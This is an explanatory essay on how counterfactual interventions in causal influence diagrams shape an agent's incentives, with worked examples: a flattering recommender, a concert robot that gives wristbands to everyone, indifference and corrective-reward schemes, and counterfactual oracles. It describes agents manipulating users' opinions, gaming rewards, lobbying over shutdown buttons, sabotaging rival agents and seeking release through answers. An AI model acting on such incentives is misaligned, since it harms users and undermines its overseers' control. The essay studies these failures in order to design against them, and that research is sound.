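# How the placement of a counterfactual intervention shapes what an agent optimizes

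## How can an intervention change what an agent wants?

A counterfactual intervention hypothetically sets one variable in a system to a chosen value, regardless of what would normally determine it, and everything that depends on that variable changes accordingly. Statisticians and philosophers use these interventions to define cause and effect. AI safety researchers also use them to shape the objective of an artificial agent, which is any system that chooses its actions to score well on some measure.

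An agent can often get a good score in ways its designers don't want. A system that recommends articles can get more clicks by changing its readers' opinions. An "oracle", a system that only answers questions, can improve its accuracy by making forecasts that cause themselves to come true. A robot with an off switch may do better on its task if nobody can reach the switch. Penalizing every such behavior in the score is hard, so designers can instead keep the score and change the world in which they compute it. For example, they can rate the recommender as though opinions had stayed the same, or the oracle as though nobody had read its answer. The agent still acts in the real world, but it now has reason to bring about whatever would score well in the altered one. Which outcomes those are depends on where the designers make the change.

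### Causal graphs and the do-operator

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects, with no loops. Each variable has a structural function, which sets its value from its parents (the nodes with arrows into it) and a background term for everything the model leaves out. In a small example from *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (Makhija, 2026), A equals its background term, B equals A plus another background term, and C is twice B, so the graph is A → B → C.

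In Judea Pearl's notation, do(B = 7) means replacing the rule for B with the constant 7. This removes the arrow from A to B in the graph. C becomes 14, and A keeps its value because effects only follow the direction of the arrows.

Conditioning on B = 7, by contrast, leaves every rule and arrow in place and restricts attention to the cases in which B happens to be 7. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, shows the difference with a sprinkler that runs half the time. The grass is healthy with probability 0.9 when the sprinkler runs and 0.1 when it does not. A neighbour who sees healthy grass and conditions on it should put the probability that the sprinkler is on at 0.9. Now suppose the owner lays healthy turf from a nursery, which is the intervention do(grass = healthy). If the neighbour knows this, she should put the probability at 0.5, because the new turf neither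 affects the sprinkler nor gives evidence about whether it is on.

In the other direction, seeing the sprinkler on and switching it on both give healthy grass a probability of 0.9. They agree only because nothing in this model affects the sprinkler. If the model also includes the season, as in *Testing Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2013), a running sprinkler is a sign of dry weather unless somebody has just turned it on by hand. Better records of sprinklers and lawns would not be enough to predict what an intervention does. Hammond, Everitt, Richens and colleagues (2023) point out in *Causality: A Brief Introduction* that the same joint probabilities fit an arrow in either direction, so the calculation also needs the graph.

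### Decisions, utilities and paths

A causal influence diagram is a causal model in which some nodes are marked as decisions and others as utilities. A decision node has arrows into it from whatever the agent can observe, but the model doesn't specify the node's structural function. The agent supplies that function, which is called the agent's policy. An optimal policy maximizes the expected sum of the utility nodes.

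An intervention can change an agent's behaviour only if it affects the agent's choice of policy. Hammond and colleagues imagine a Mr Jones who waters his lawn to keep it green. If someone tells him beforehand that they are about to change the grass, he may choose a different policy for the sprinkler. If they change it without telling him, he waters as before. Safety designs depend on the agent choosing its policy as the informed Mr Jones does, based on the edited model, whether in training or in planning.

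The instrumental control incentive, from *Agent Incentives* (2021) by Tom Everitt and colleagues, connects the graph to the agent's motives. An agent has this incentive over a variable X if it can change its utility by influencing X, so its decision must affect X and X must affect its utility. The earlier "intervention incentive", from *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) by Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, covered any variable that an agent would benefit from controlling. In *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020), Carey, Langlois and colleagues objected that a chess program would then always have an incentive over its opponent's immediate resignation, even if it had no way to cause it.

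The exact definition needs a nested counterfactual, which is a question about a world that mixes two courses of events. Carey and colleagues give the example of a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online. Suppose she keeps it offline. We can then ask how well her students would have done in the test if the lecture had stayed offline but attendance had been what it would have been with the lecture online. The answer isolates the part of the decision's effect on test performance that comes through attendance.

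Write X_d for the value that X would have taken under an alternative decision d, and U with the subscript X_d for the utility when X takes that value and everything else follows the decision actually made. There is an instrumental control incentive over X if, for every optimal policy π*, the agent can face some situation s with some alternative d such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid s] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid s].$$

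*The Reasons that Agents Act*, a paper on intention, tests whether the agent's choice would matter if the agent could steer the variable separately from everything else the decision affects.

Applying that definition directly requires numbers that designers seldom have. The path criterion in *Agent Incentives* requires only the graph. A diagram admits an instrumental control incentive over X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) establishes the same graphical condition for intention.

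To prove this, first suppose that no such path exists. Then either the decision cannot affect X, so X_d equals X, or X cannot affect utility. In both cases the two expectations are equal. Now suppose that a path does exist. Let the decision be 0 or 1, and let every variable along the path copy the one before it. The best decision is 1, which gives a utility of 1, but setting X to the value it would have had under decision 0 lowers the utility to 0.

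The second half of the argument builds only one model that fits the graph. The criterion can therefore rule out an incentive when the path is missing, whatever the numbers are, but a path shows only that some numbers would produce the incentive, not how strong it would be. The verdict also depends on how the modeller draws the diagram, even when the machine is the same. Carey describes a Q-learner, a system that estimates the reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If the whole system counts as the agent and the reward as its utility, a path runs through the next state of the environment. If only the component that picks the highest estimate counts as the agent, its effect on the next state is just a side effect.

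### A recommender that flatters

Suppose a recommender chooses between a plain item and a flattering one. The user's opinion shifts with probability 0.2 after the plain item and 0.8 after the flattering one. A user whose opinion has shifted clicks 10 times, and any other user clicks 4 times. The plain item gets 2 more clicks in either case because it is the better read. So the decision affects clicks both directly and through the user's opinion.

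On average the plain item earns 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 + 2 = 7.2 clicks and the flattering item earns 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8, so the agent shows the flattering item. To check for the incentive, we keep the flattering item on the screen but set the opinion to what it would have been after the plain one. Expected clicks drop from 8.8 to 5.2, so the incentive is present. Compared with the plain item, the flattering item gains 3.6 clicks through the opinion and loses 2 directly, for a net gain of 1.6.

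Suppose the designers now score the agent with the opinion set by intervention. The scoring model then has no arrow from the decision to the opinion, and so no path from the decision through the opinion.

| World in which the agent is scored | Plain item | Flattering item | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real world | 7.2 | 8.8 | Flattering, by 1.6 |
| Opinion set to "shifted" | 12 | 10 | Plain, by 2 |
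| Opinion set to "not shifted" | 6 | 4 | Plain, by 2 |
| Opinion drawn as it would be after the plain item | 7.2 | 5.2 | Plain, by 2 |

The agent switches to the plain item and gives up 1.6 real clicks. But the designers deleted the arrow only in the model, so what users read can still change their minds, and one in five still shifts after reading the plain item. That figure is low partly by luck. If the flattering item were worth the extra 2 clicks on its merits, it would score 2 higher under the edited objective, and four users in five would shift, although nothing in the objective rewards the shift.

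Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) argue in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* that removing the incentive is enough for safety only where the variable is "stable", meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a variable to a puzzle box, which opens under the right pressure in the right spots but survives random fumbling, or even use as a mallet. Whether political opinions are stable in this sense is a guess, and they describe proving stability as an open challenge.

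A designer who cannot accept the side effects might instead penalize the agent for any change in the opinion. But, as Carey notes, the penalty gives the agent an incentive to control the opinion to keep it from changing, because it adds a new path from the decision through the opinion to utility.

### Where, what and how

Every design that scores an agent on an altered world must specify where to intervene, what value to impose and how to obtain the counterfactual score.

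The intervention point is the variable, event or causal path that the objective alters. Makhija proves that an outcome depends only on interventions at its causal ancestors, so an intervention with no causal path to utility doesn't change any score. Among interventions that do affect utility, some remove far more of the agent's incentives than others. If the user's opinion is held fixed, the recommender still has reason to find good reading. If the displayed item is held fixed, every choice earns the same number of clicks, so the agent has no reason to prefer one item to another. An intervention can also block a single path out of a variable and leave the others open.

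The imposed value is the value the altered variable is assumed to take. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) treats an intervention as the replacement of one rule with another, most commonly a constant. Designers can also impose a probability distribution, or the value the variable would have had under some baseline, such as a default action. The graph doesn't help them choose among these options. As Makhija observes, deleting arrows cannot distinguish do(A = 0) from do(A = 1), so the path criterion gives the same result for both.

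The agent's choice can still depend on the imposed probability of an opinion shift, q. In the table it does not, because the plain item's advantage is 2 clicks for every user. If instead the plain item earned 2 more clicks from users whose opinion has not shifted, and the flattering item earned 3 more from users whose opinion has, the plain item would lead by an average of 2 − 5q clicks. A baseline of showing the plain item gives q = 0.2, so the plain item leads by 1. A baseline of showing the flattering item gives q = 0.8, so the flattering item leads by 2. The two objectives therefore favor opposite items, although neither gives the agent an incentive to sway anybody.

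Once a user's opinion has changed, nobody can observe what they would have clicked if it hadn't, so the score can't be measured directly. One method is to make the counterfactual situation real occasionally. With a counterfactual oracle, for example, a random device hides some of the oracle's answers from people, and only the hidden answers earn reward.

Another way is to compute the score in an edited model. Farquhar and colleagues simulate how the protected variable would have developed under a default action, then score the candidate action with the variable set to those values. They need the simulation because experiments cannot in general identify such effects beyond a single time step, so the score's accuracy depends on the model's. Carey points to a partial remedy by Carroll and colleagues, who infer users' hidden opinions from gradual drift in their behaviour over long interactions.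 This method also requires assumptions about how opinions change.

The easiest method is to use a conditional expectation, an average over real cases in which the variable happened to have the desired value. Huber, in *Intervening is Conditioning*, argues that probabilities after an intervention can count as a kind of conditional probability, so the idea is sound in principle. It works in the recommender without changes. Users unmoved by the flattering item give 4 clicks and users unmoved by the plain item give 6, exactly as under the intervention.

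Averaging clicks over only the users unmoved by flattery stops working once a hidden trait affects both opinions and clicks. If people who are hard to sway also click less, that average understates how often a typical user with a fixed opinion would click the item. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains a machine-checked extreme case, in which one hidden coin sets both X and Y. Y is always 1 among the cases where X is 1, but if the coin is fair and X is set to 1 by hand, Y is 1 only half the time. Selection is a bigger problem for an agent that conditions on nobody having pressed its shutdown button, because the agent's own actions can affect which cases remain.

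## What happens when the intervention is moved within one problem?

In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke devised a small example that lets us try several placements of the intervention on the same robot. The robot works at a concert, where it hands out wristbands marked "18 and over" at the door and later sells drinks to the people who wear them.

Half the guests are adults. The robot can see whether a guest looks adult, and appearance is right two times in three. It can give a band, withhold one, or check the guest's ID. If it checks the ID, it loses 1 point but always gets the band right. People then check 1 guest in 100 at random. If the band is wrong, they correct it and the robot loses 1 point. At the bar, the robot gains 1 point for a drink sold to a guest with a band and loses 1 point for a drink sold to a guest without one. It sees the band and any penalty, but it doesn't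 notice a check that finds nothing wrong.

Each reward works well alone. For a guest who looks adult, the expected penalty is 1/300 with a band and 2/300 without, so the robot gives the band. For a guest who looks underage, the penalties are reversed, so the robot withholds the band. The bar reward makes the robot serve exactly the guests with bands.

When the designers add the two rewards together, the robot scores higher by banding everyone. Suppose that of 600 guests, 300 look adult (200 adults and 100 minors) and 300 look underage (100 adults and 200 minors). If the robot bands honestly, by looks, people catch one banded minor and one adult without a band. The robot then sells 300 drinks and loses 2 points in penalties, for 298 points, or 149/300 per guest. If it bands everyone, people catch 3 of the 300 minors. It sells 597 drinks and loses 3 points in penalties, for 594 points, or 99/100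 per guest. So it bands everyone and serves 297 minors, compared with 99 under honest banding.

In the causal graph, a path runs from the banding decision through the band to the bar reward, so the robot has an instrumental control incentive over the band. Deleting the band from the bar reward would remove this incentive, but then the robot would have no reason to look at bands when it sells drinks. The designers want the band to determine whether the robot sells a drink, without the prospect of a sale influencing the banding decision.

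### Events the robot cannot make more likely

Several of the remedies rely on unriggable events. An event X is unriggable if, after any history h, its probability is the same whichever policy the robot follows from then on:

$$P(X \mid h, \pi) = P(X \mid h, \pi') \quad \text{for all policies } \pi, \pi'.$$

"This guest has a band at the bar" is very riggable. If a guest looks underage, the robot can raise the probability of this event from 1/300 to 298/300 by handing over a band. "This guest is an adult" is unriggable, because the guest's age doesn't depend on anything the robot does. "People check this guest" is also unriggable, because people choose whom to check at random. The robot's estimates of unriggable events will still change as evidence comes in, but no policy moves them in one direction on average.

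Unriggability fixes how often an event happens, but an agent may still be able to choose the circumstances in which it happens. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes a chess program that plays White or Black depending on a coin flip and gets a point if its own side wins. Before the flip, the program can swap the two rewards, so that it gets a point for a Black win when it plays White and for a White win when it plays Black. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so the arrangement is unriggable. But the program makes the swap, because losing a game on purpose is much easier than winning one. The robot can't choose the circumstances in this way with ages or random checks, because its actions don't affect them at all.

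### The band the guest would have had

The policy counterfactual replaces the real band in the bar reward with a hypothetical one. The robot gains a point for serving a guest who would have had a band if the robot had checked every ID, and loses a point for serving anyone else. The intervention sets the robot's own earlier policy to a baseline of "always check". Under that baseline, adults get bands and minors don't, so the robot is now trying to sell drinks to adults.

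Handing out a band no longer makes a sale more valuable, so the robot goes back to giving bands to guests who look adult. At the bar, it serves anyone it thinks is more likely than not to be an adult. If people have removed a guest's band, the robot learns that the guest is a minor and refuses to sell. If they have added one, it learns that the guest is an adult and sells. If everything goes to plan, exactly the guests with bands get drinks.

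But the real band now matters only as evidence of age. Suppose a guest looks adult and the robot fails to hand over a band, perhaps because the dispenser jams. If no penalty follows, the robot still puts the chance that the guest is an adult at about 66 percent, so it sells them a drink without a band. Or suppose the organizers cut the band off an adult who has had too much to drink. Removing the band gives no evidence of the guest's age, so the robot keeps serving.

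People lose control here because the objective refers to a course of events that they can no longer change. Armstrong and colleagues illustrate the same construction with an agent told to maximize whatever reward people would have written in an envelope if they had never switched it on. The agent gains nothing by writing its own message. But if people watch it work, change their minds and write something else, that message doesn't change its goal either. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify a reward-learning process while the agent runs, the process will almost certainly be riggable, so the designers give up some control in return for protection against rigging.

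### Counting only the guests whom people check

The causal counterfactual restores the real band's authority. It uses two unriggable auxiliary events. Y₀ is the event that people check the guest and the guest is an adult, and Y₁ is the event that they check the guest and the guest is a minor. The robot gains a point for a drink if Y₀ holds, loses a point if Y₁ holds, and gets nothing for a drink sold to the 99 in 100 guests whom people don't check. The penalties for wrong bands and for checking ID stay the same.

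At the bar, the robot doesn't know whether people have checked a guest who got no correction. If the guest has a band, Y₁ is impossible, because people would have removed a minor's band. Y₀ is still possible, so selling has a positive expected reward. If the guest has no band, Y₀ is impossible and Y₁ may hold, so selling has a negative expected reward. The robot therefore follows the band, even when the dispenser has jammed. (The labels have to go this way round. With Y₀ and Y₁ exchanged, the robot would serve only the guests without bands.)

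At the door, the robot predicts that its banding won't affect its income from drinks. Every adult people check ends up with a band and buys a drink, and every minor they check ends up without a band. Only the penalties depend on the robot's choice, so it gives bands to the guests who look adult. Those guests also get the drinks, except in the few cases that people correct.

This works because the guests who count resemble the guests who don't. If people tended to pick nervous guests, and minors were three times as likely as adults to be picked, then checked minors would outnumber checked adults by 3 to 2 among the guests who look adult, and the robot would stop giving bands to anyone who looks adult. Armstrong describes a similar weakness in *All the indifference designs*, where pressing a button is meant to change an agent's goal but occasionally fails to. The agent then treats cases where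 people pressed the button and it failed as a stand-in for cases where they chose not to press it, although people may behave quite differently in the two.

### Acting as if a check always happens

Effective disbelief makes an agent act as though some event were impossible, while its beliefs stay accurate. For the robot, the event is that nobody checks the guest. The designers give the robot the original sum of rewards if a check takes place and a constant, such as zero, if it doesn't.

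To see why this is equivalent to disbelief, let X be an unriggable event with probability p, and let R be the original reward. The new reward R′ equals a constant c if X happens and R if it doesn't. Under a policy π, the expected new reward is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[R'] = p\,c + (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R \mid \text{not } X].$$

Since X is unriggable, p and the whole first term are the same for every policy. The factor 1 − p is positive unless X is certain, so the policy with the highest expected R′ is the one with the highest expected R given that X does not happen. An agent that was sure X would never happen would choose the same policy. The argument applies again after each new observation, with p updated.

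If an agent could rig X, the first step would fail, and an agent with a generous c would try to bring X about. The formula conditions on X not happening. This is safe here because the checks are random, so among guests who look alike, the ones people check are no different from the rest.

When a check seems certain, the robot expects to lose a third of a point by giving a band to a guest who looks underage. One time in three, the guest is an adult and buys a drink. Two times in three, people remove the band and impose the penalty. Withholding the band breaks even, because if the guest is an adult, the robot is penalized but the guest then gets a band and buys a drink. So the robot decides whom to band by how old they look and sells drinks according to the band a guest really has, as it does under the causal counterfactual.

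The value of p drops out of the comparison, so in theory one check in a million would be enough. But if the robot could see that the inspectors had gone home, X would be certain, every choice would score c, and the robot would have no reason to prefer one choice over another. It would also take terrible bets. Suppose a bet gains 1 point if people check the guest and loses 50 if they don't. The robot would accept it despite an average loss of 49.49 points, because the 50-point loss occurs only in cases excluded from its objective.

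### Cancelling the gain from later sales

The last remedy leaves the band, the guests and the checks alone and changes what the robot receives when it moves from one job to the next. Suppose it should pursue a reward R until time t and another reward R′ afterwards. At the changeover it gets a corrective reward

$$C = V^*(R) - V(R'),$$

where V*(R) is what it could still have earned by pursuing R as well as possible, and V(R′) is what it now expects to earn from R′.

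Before the changeover, the robot expects a total of its R so far, plus its later R′, plus C. The later R′ cancels the −V(R′) in C, which leaves its R so far plus V*(R). An agent that would go on pursuing R would expect the same total, so the robot plans as if no change were coming. After the changeover, it has already received C and can't alter it, so only R′ is left to maximize.

At the concert, R is the banding reward and R′ the bar reward. Once a guest leaves the door, banding earns nothing more, so V*(R) is zero. A guest with a band is worth 1 point in future sales and a guest without one is worth nothing, so C is −1 for the first and 0 for the second. The robot therefore gains nothing overall from handing out extra bands, and it decides whom to band by how guests look. At the bar it has already lost the 1 point, so it sells to each guest who actually has a band to recover it.

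The designers don't have to work out the balancing amount beforehand. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) simulates an agent that builds cars and switches to electric ones once people press a button. With a reward of 2 per electric car, the agent leaves the button alone. At 1.5 it lobbies to delay the press, and at 2.5 it lobbies to hasten it. If people set the reward only when they press the button, the agent can lobby them over how large it should be. It is simpler to have the agent calculate the balancing amount itself when the button is pressed.

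But exact cancellation leaves the robot, while it works at the door, with no reason to stock the bar or even to preserve the software that will make it sell drinks. It would be just as willing to delete itself and leave behind a successor that pursued only banding. *Human Control* (2023) describes similar gaps when designers use such payments to compensate an agent for being shut down.

A partial fix is to cancel slightly less than the full amount. The robot then keeps a small share ε of its later earnings, which gives it some reason to protect the arrangement. But if ε exceeds 1/297, the robot bands everyone again, because banding a guest who looks underage raises the chance of a sale by 297/300 and the expected penalty by only 1/300. A smaller share avoids this problem at the concert, but for any fixed share, other pairs of rewards would distort the agent's behavior before the change.

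The compensation also covers only the changes it was designed for. Armstrong (2019), in *Indifference*, imagines two self-driving cars training on an icy track, where controllers brake a skidding car and compensate it for the lost reward. Neither car has a reason to avoid being braked, but each learns to force the other onto the ice. Armstrong proposes applying a correction to every car whenever any car's goal changes. If getting its rival braked would raise a car's chance of winning from 40 to 100 percent, that car receives a correction of −0.6 and the rival receives +0.6. David Manheim objects in a comment on Armstrong's post that this requires detailed knowledge of all the agents, so a newcomer could upset the balance.

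### What the robot would pay for a correct answer

All four remedies stop the robot from banding everyone, but they give it different reasons to care about a guest's real age. The table shows the expected score for each choice at the door, in units of 1/300 of a point, assuming the robot then makes the highest-scoring choice at the bar.

| Objective | Looks adult: band | Looks adult: no band | Looks adult: check ID | Looks underage: band | Looks underage: no band | Looks underage: check ID |
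|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 298 | 0 | −100 | 296 | 0 | −200 |
| Policy counterfactual | 100 | 98 | −100 | −2 | 0 | −200 |
| Causal counterfactual | 1 | 0 | −298 | −1 | 0 | −299 |
| Effective disbelief | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −2 |
| Corrective reward | −1 | −2 | −300 | −2 | −1 | −300 |

The causal counterfactual and effective disbelief agree on the scores for giving and withholding a band. They differ only in how they score the robot's own ID check, since the penalty for checking counts in full under the causal counterfactual but only one time in a hundred under effective disbelief.

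If the robot loses 1 point for each ID it checks, no version of it checks IDs. Suppose it loses only a tenth of a point instead. Under effective disbelief, the robot checks everyone, because it acts as if people will discover every mistake, and it would do so for any loss below a third of a point. The policy counterfactual has the same threshold, because the robot loses a point for serving a minor whether or not anybody finds out. Under the causal counterfactual and the corrective reward, checking only helps the robot avoid a penalty that comes 1 time in 300, so it would accept a loss of at most 1/300 of a point per check. In these two cases, the robot keeps judging guests by their looks and serves 99 minors in every 600 guests.

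## What does an oracle predict if only unread answers are scored?

The concert robot could raise its later income by handing out wristbands. An oracle has a similar influence because people act on its answers. Everitt and colleagues imagine a respected system that predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, the company fails, and the system receives the full score for accuracy. A prediction that comes true because people read it is called self-confirming.

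### Why a score for accuracy rewards influence

A proper scoring rule is a formula that gives a forecaster the highest score, on average, for reporting what it really expects. For a yes-or-no event with reported probability p, the quadratic rule gives a score of 2p − p² − (1 − p)² if the event happens and 2(1 − p) − p² − (1 − p)² if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, and the report can't change q, the best report is p = q.

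Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, study what happens when the report can change q. In one example, a newspaper's AI forecasts the chance p of a bank run. Readers decide whether to withdraw their money, and the true chance becomes

$$f(p) = p - \tfrac{3}{2}(p - 0.1)(p - 0.6)(p - 0.9).$$

Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 percent are self-confirming, because each makes the chance of a run equal to the forecast. Under the quadratic rule, forecasts of 10 and 90 percent both score 0.82 on average. A forecast of 100 percent averages 0.892, the highest of any forecast, because it raises the chance of a run to 94.6 percent and a nearly certain event is easy to forecast well. So the oracle does best by announcing a run, even though a forecast of 10 percent would have been exactly right and the bank would probably have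 survived.

Changing the scoring rule doesn't solve the problem in general. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest report is optimal), readers could respond so that the highest-scoring forecast is inaccurate, even if exactly one self-confirming forecast exists. For yes-or-no questions, a rule can make the error arbitrarily small if its designer knows a limit on how strongly readers respond. But the stakes then differ enormously from one probability to another, and with three or more outcomes no proper rule achieves this. In about 950 simulated cases with five outcomes, the average Euclidean distance between the highest-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.1. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, adds audits to the model and constructs rules that discourage manipulation, but only for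 yes-or-no forecasts.

### Paying only for hidden answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) keep the scoring rule but change when it applies. As a worst case, they assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent and that at least one possible answer would get people to release it.

In their design, the counterfactual oracle, someone asks about a quantity F, such as a company's profit, and the oracle gives an answer o. A random device then decides whether an erasure event E occurs. If it does, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits until F is known and pays the oracle a score S(F, o). If no erasure occurs, the oracle gets zero and shuts down, and only then do people read its answer. With I_E equal to 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, the reward is

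$$R = I_E\,S(F, o).$$

The reward must also cover only the current episode, or the oracle could use an answer that people read today to earn more tomorrow.

When people read the answer, it affects the world, so the design cuts the causal graph's arrow from the world to the reward. The world affects the reward only when the answer stays hidden, which cuts the arrow from the answer to the world. As a result, no path runs from the answer through the world to the reward. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) draws the design as two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy, and the reward comes from the copy in which nobody reads it.

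For numerical forecasts, Armstrong and O'Rourke build a proper scoring rule from any differentiable, strictly convex function g:

$$S(F, o) = g(o) + (F - o)\,g'(o).$$

This is the height, at F, of the tangent line to g at o. If F has mean m and the answer can't change that mean, the expected score is the height of the line at m. Because g is strictly convex, it lies above this line everywhere except at o, so the expected score is at most g(m), with equality only if o = m. With g(o) = o², the rule becomes 2oF − o², which equals F² − (F − o)².

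The oracle's best answer follows in three steps. First, the reward is zero without an erasure, and the random device ignores the answer, so P(E) is the same for every o:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid o] = P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F, o) \mid E, o].$$

Second, nobody reads an erased answer, so within erased episodes the answer doesn't affect F:

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid o] = P(E)\,\mathbb{E}[S(F, o) \mid E].$$

Third, S is a proper scoring rule, so this is highest when the answer equals the mean of F in erased episodes:

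$$o^* = \mathbb{E}(F \mid E).$$

When only unread answers are scored, an answer that would get the oracle released earns nothing if people read it and scores badly if they don't. If the chance of a bank run is 5 percent when nobody sees a forecast, the oracle answers 5 percent. Under the newspaper's formula, publishing that answer raises the chance only to 8.5 percent.

This is another case of effective disbelief. The agent disregards the event that people read the answer, because its reward is then a constant zero. P(E) only scales the reward, so in theory the oracle gives the same answers whether erasures are rare or frequent. Since the device chooses at random, conditioning on an erasure gives the same expectation as an intervention that hides the answer.

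### Three figures for one company

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design on 26 fictional companies, whose profits would be 25, 24 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw a forecast. When people see one, the profit becomes 70 percent of that base figure plus 60 percent of the forecast. The oracle, a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, receives a company's name, forecasts its profit and learns only from erased episodes.

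The network's squared error falls to zero on erased episodes but not on published ones. Once it has learned the base profits, each published forecast is too low by 30 percent of the company's base profit. If people ask about all the companies equally often, the average squared error on published forecasts should settle near 19.1.

For a company with a base profit of 6, the oracle answers 6. People read this, and the profit becomes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8. Publishing 7.8 instead wouldn't be accurate either, because the profit would then rise to 8.88. The self-confirming forecast f solves

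$$f = 0.7 \times 6 + 0.6f,$$

which gives f = 10.5.

An oracle scored on published answers might not even choose 10.5. It would if the score were −(F − o)², since the error there is zero. The rule 2oF − o² differs from this only by the term F², which doesn't affect the best forecast as long as the oracle can't affect F. But with published forecasts, F is 4.2 + 0.6o, so the score becomes 8.4o + 0.2o², which keeps growing with the forecast. A forecast of 10.5 scores about 110 points, while a forecast of 100 scores 2,840, although the company then makes only 64.2.

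Which of the three figures is useful depends on the user's decision. An investor who buys after publication cares about 7.8, the profit the company will actually make. She can work it out from the oracle's answer only if she knows how the public reacts to forecasts. If she takes 6 as her estimate, she assumes that the forecast changes little. *Predicting perverse donors* argues more generally that outcomes with and without a prediction should be similar only if the prediction hardly changes behavior.

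The only public forecast that turns out to be right is 10.5. Oesterheld and colleagues use such self-confirming forecasts as their standard of honesty, because readers can't rely on a report that may be far from the truth. Developers can also reach one unintentionally by repeatedly retraining the network on published profits, which moves its forecasts from 6 to 7.8, 8.88 and 9.53, and on towards 10.5.

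But a self-confirming forecast can be a poor guide to action. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) describes a patient whose risk of illness is 50 percent without treatment and 10 percent with it. If doctors treat patients in proportion to their risk scores, the patient's score might settle at 30 percent, because doctors who see that score give a milder treatment that leaves the risk at 30 percent. To decide how much treatment the patient needs, though, they should know that the untreated risk is 50 percent. The counterfactual oracle gives this kind of figure, which is most useful to people who haven't yet decided how to respond.

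### Erasure as a choice of training data

The design is close to ordinary machine learning. Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, points out that "erasure" just means an episode has become training data. An automated system compares the oracle's output with a label, here the true outcome, which the output can't influence. The oracle also keeps learning while people use it, so it can adapt as the world changes.

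A system trained once on old stock prices has labels that its answers couldn't have affected. Everitt, Kumar and colleagues note that after deployment it keeps predicting as if its answers can't affect prices, whether or not they do. The danger comes when developers retrain it on prices that its forecasts have moved. Random erasure lets them collect new data without that influence.

The random choice also links the hidden episodes to the published ones. Paul Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* proposes to choose which cases to label only after the system has acted on them. If the system can't predict the choice, there can be no noticeable difference between training cases and the rest, so good behavior on the first must carry over to the second. In the company experiment, the network does carry its behavior over, since it answers 6 whether or not anyone will read the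 answer. Its error on published forecasts comes entirely from the public's reaction. (It is less clear that a more capable model would adopt the intended objective: *Underspecification of Oracle AI* considers an oracle blind to its own influence unlikely to arise by default.)

Nor does the design need a reward. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, adapts it to a system that only predicts the next item in a series of observations. After some predictions, people erase the output and add a special message, e, to the system's history. The system learns what tends to follow e. It then makes every prediction as if e had just appeared, including those that people will read. If no information leaks out, then for any history h, next observation x and possible predictions p and p′,

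$$P(x \mid h, e, p) = P(x \mid h, e, p').$$

Without the added e, a system that took its own influence into account would have to look for a self-confirming prediction. Users can compare the two kinds of prediction to estimate how much influence a forecast would have. For the company with a base profit of 6, the predictions would be 10.5 without e and 6 with it.

The message must appear at random, because the system treats it as evidence. If people erased predictions only in quiet weeks, the system would learn what usually happens in quiet weeks and predict that for every other week too.

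### Questions worth asking

Since only hidden answers earn a score, a question is suitable only if an automated system can check the answer without anyone reading it. Armstrong had to remind people of this when he ran a 2019 contest for good questions. The answer must also refer to something that happens after the answer is erased. Asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment when the answer stays hidden.

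An oracle scored only on unread answers is poorly suited to questions about the effects of its own forecast. If someone asks how many people will act on the forecast, the highest-scoring answer is zero, since nobody acts on a forecast they can't read. Base rates, the weather and the results of planned experiments are safer subjects, as long as the forecast would hardly affect them.

The answers can be long, and people can ask several questions at once if the oracle's reward is the sum of its scores. They can also ask for the most likely outcome and its probability. For that question, Armstrong and O'Rourke use an increasing function g in the scoring rule. An oracle that honestly reports a probability P earns g(P) on average, so it does best by naming the most likely outcome.

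Questions about choices need more preparation. Armstrong's *Contest* supposes that a funder wants to find the best of a million AI safety projects. The funder commits to choosing two teams at random after an erasure, funding both for a year and comparing their results. The oracle can then name the team it expects to outperform the others most consistently. But if the funder can score an answer only when the named team is one of the two chosen, each erasure has a 2 in a million chance of producing a score. A shortlist of ten teams raises that chance to 1 in 5.

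According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest*, the contest's best entries for this design used the oracle to automate or speed up difficult human work. One entrant suggested asking it to predict the best posts on an AI safety forum over some future period. If the answer is erased unread, people write the posts themselves, and a program scores the oracle on how similar its predictions are to theirs. The answer describes a world without the oracle, which is useful here because users want the work that people would otherwise have had to do.

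### The cost of hiding answers

Every erasure leaves somebody without an answer, and asking a second oracle the same question could bring back the influence that the erasure removed. Erasing answers less often leaves fewer people without one but slows down learning. If the device erases 1 answer in 100, the oracle needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 scored answers. It also has to wait for the outcomes, so it can't learn from a forecast of profits in three months until those months have passed.

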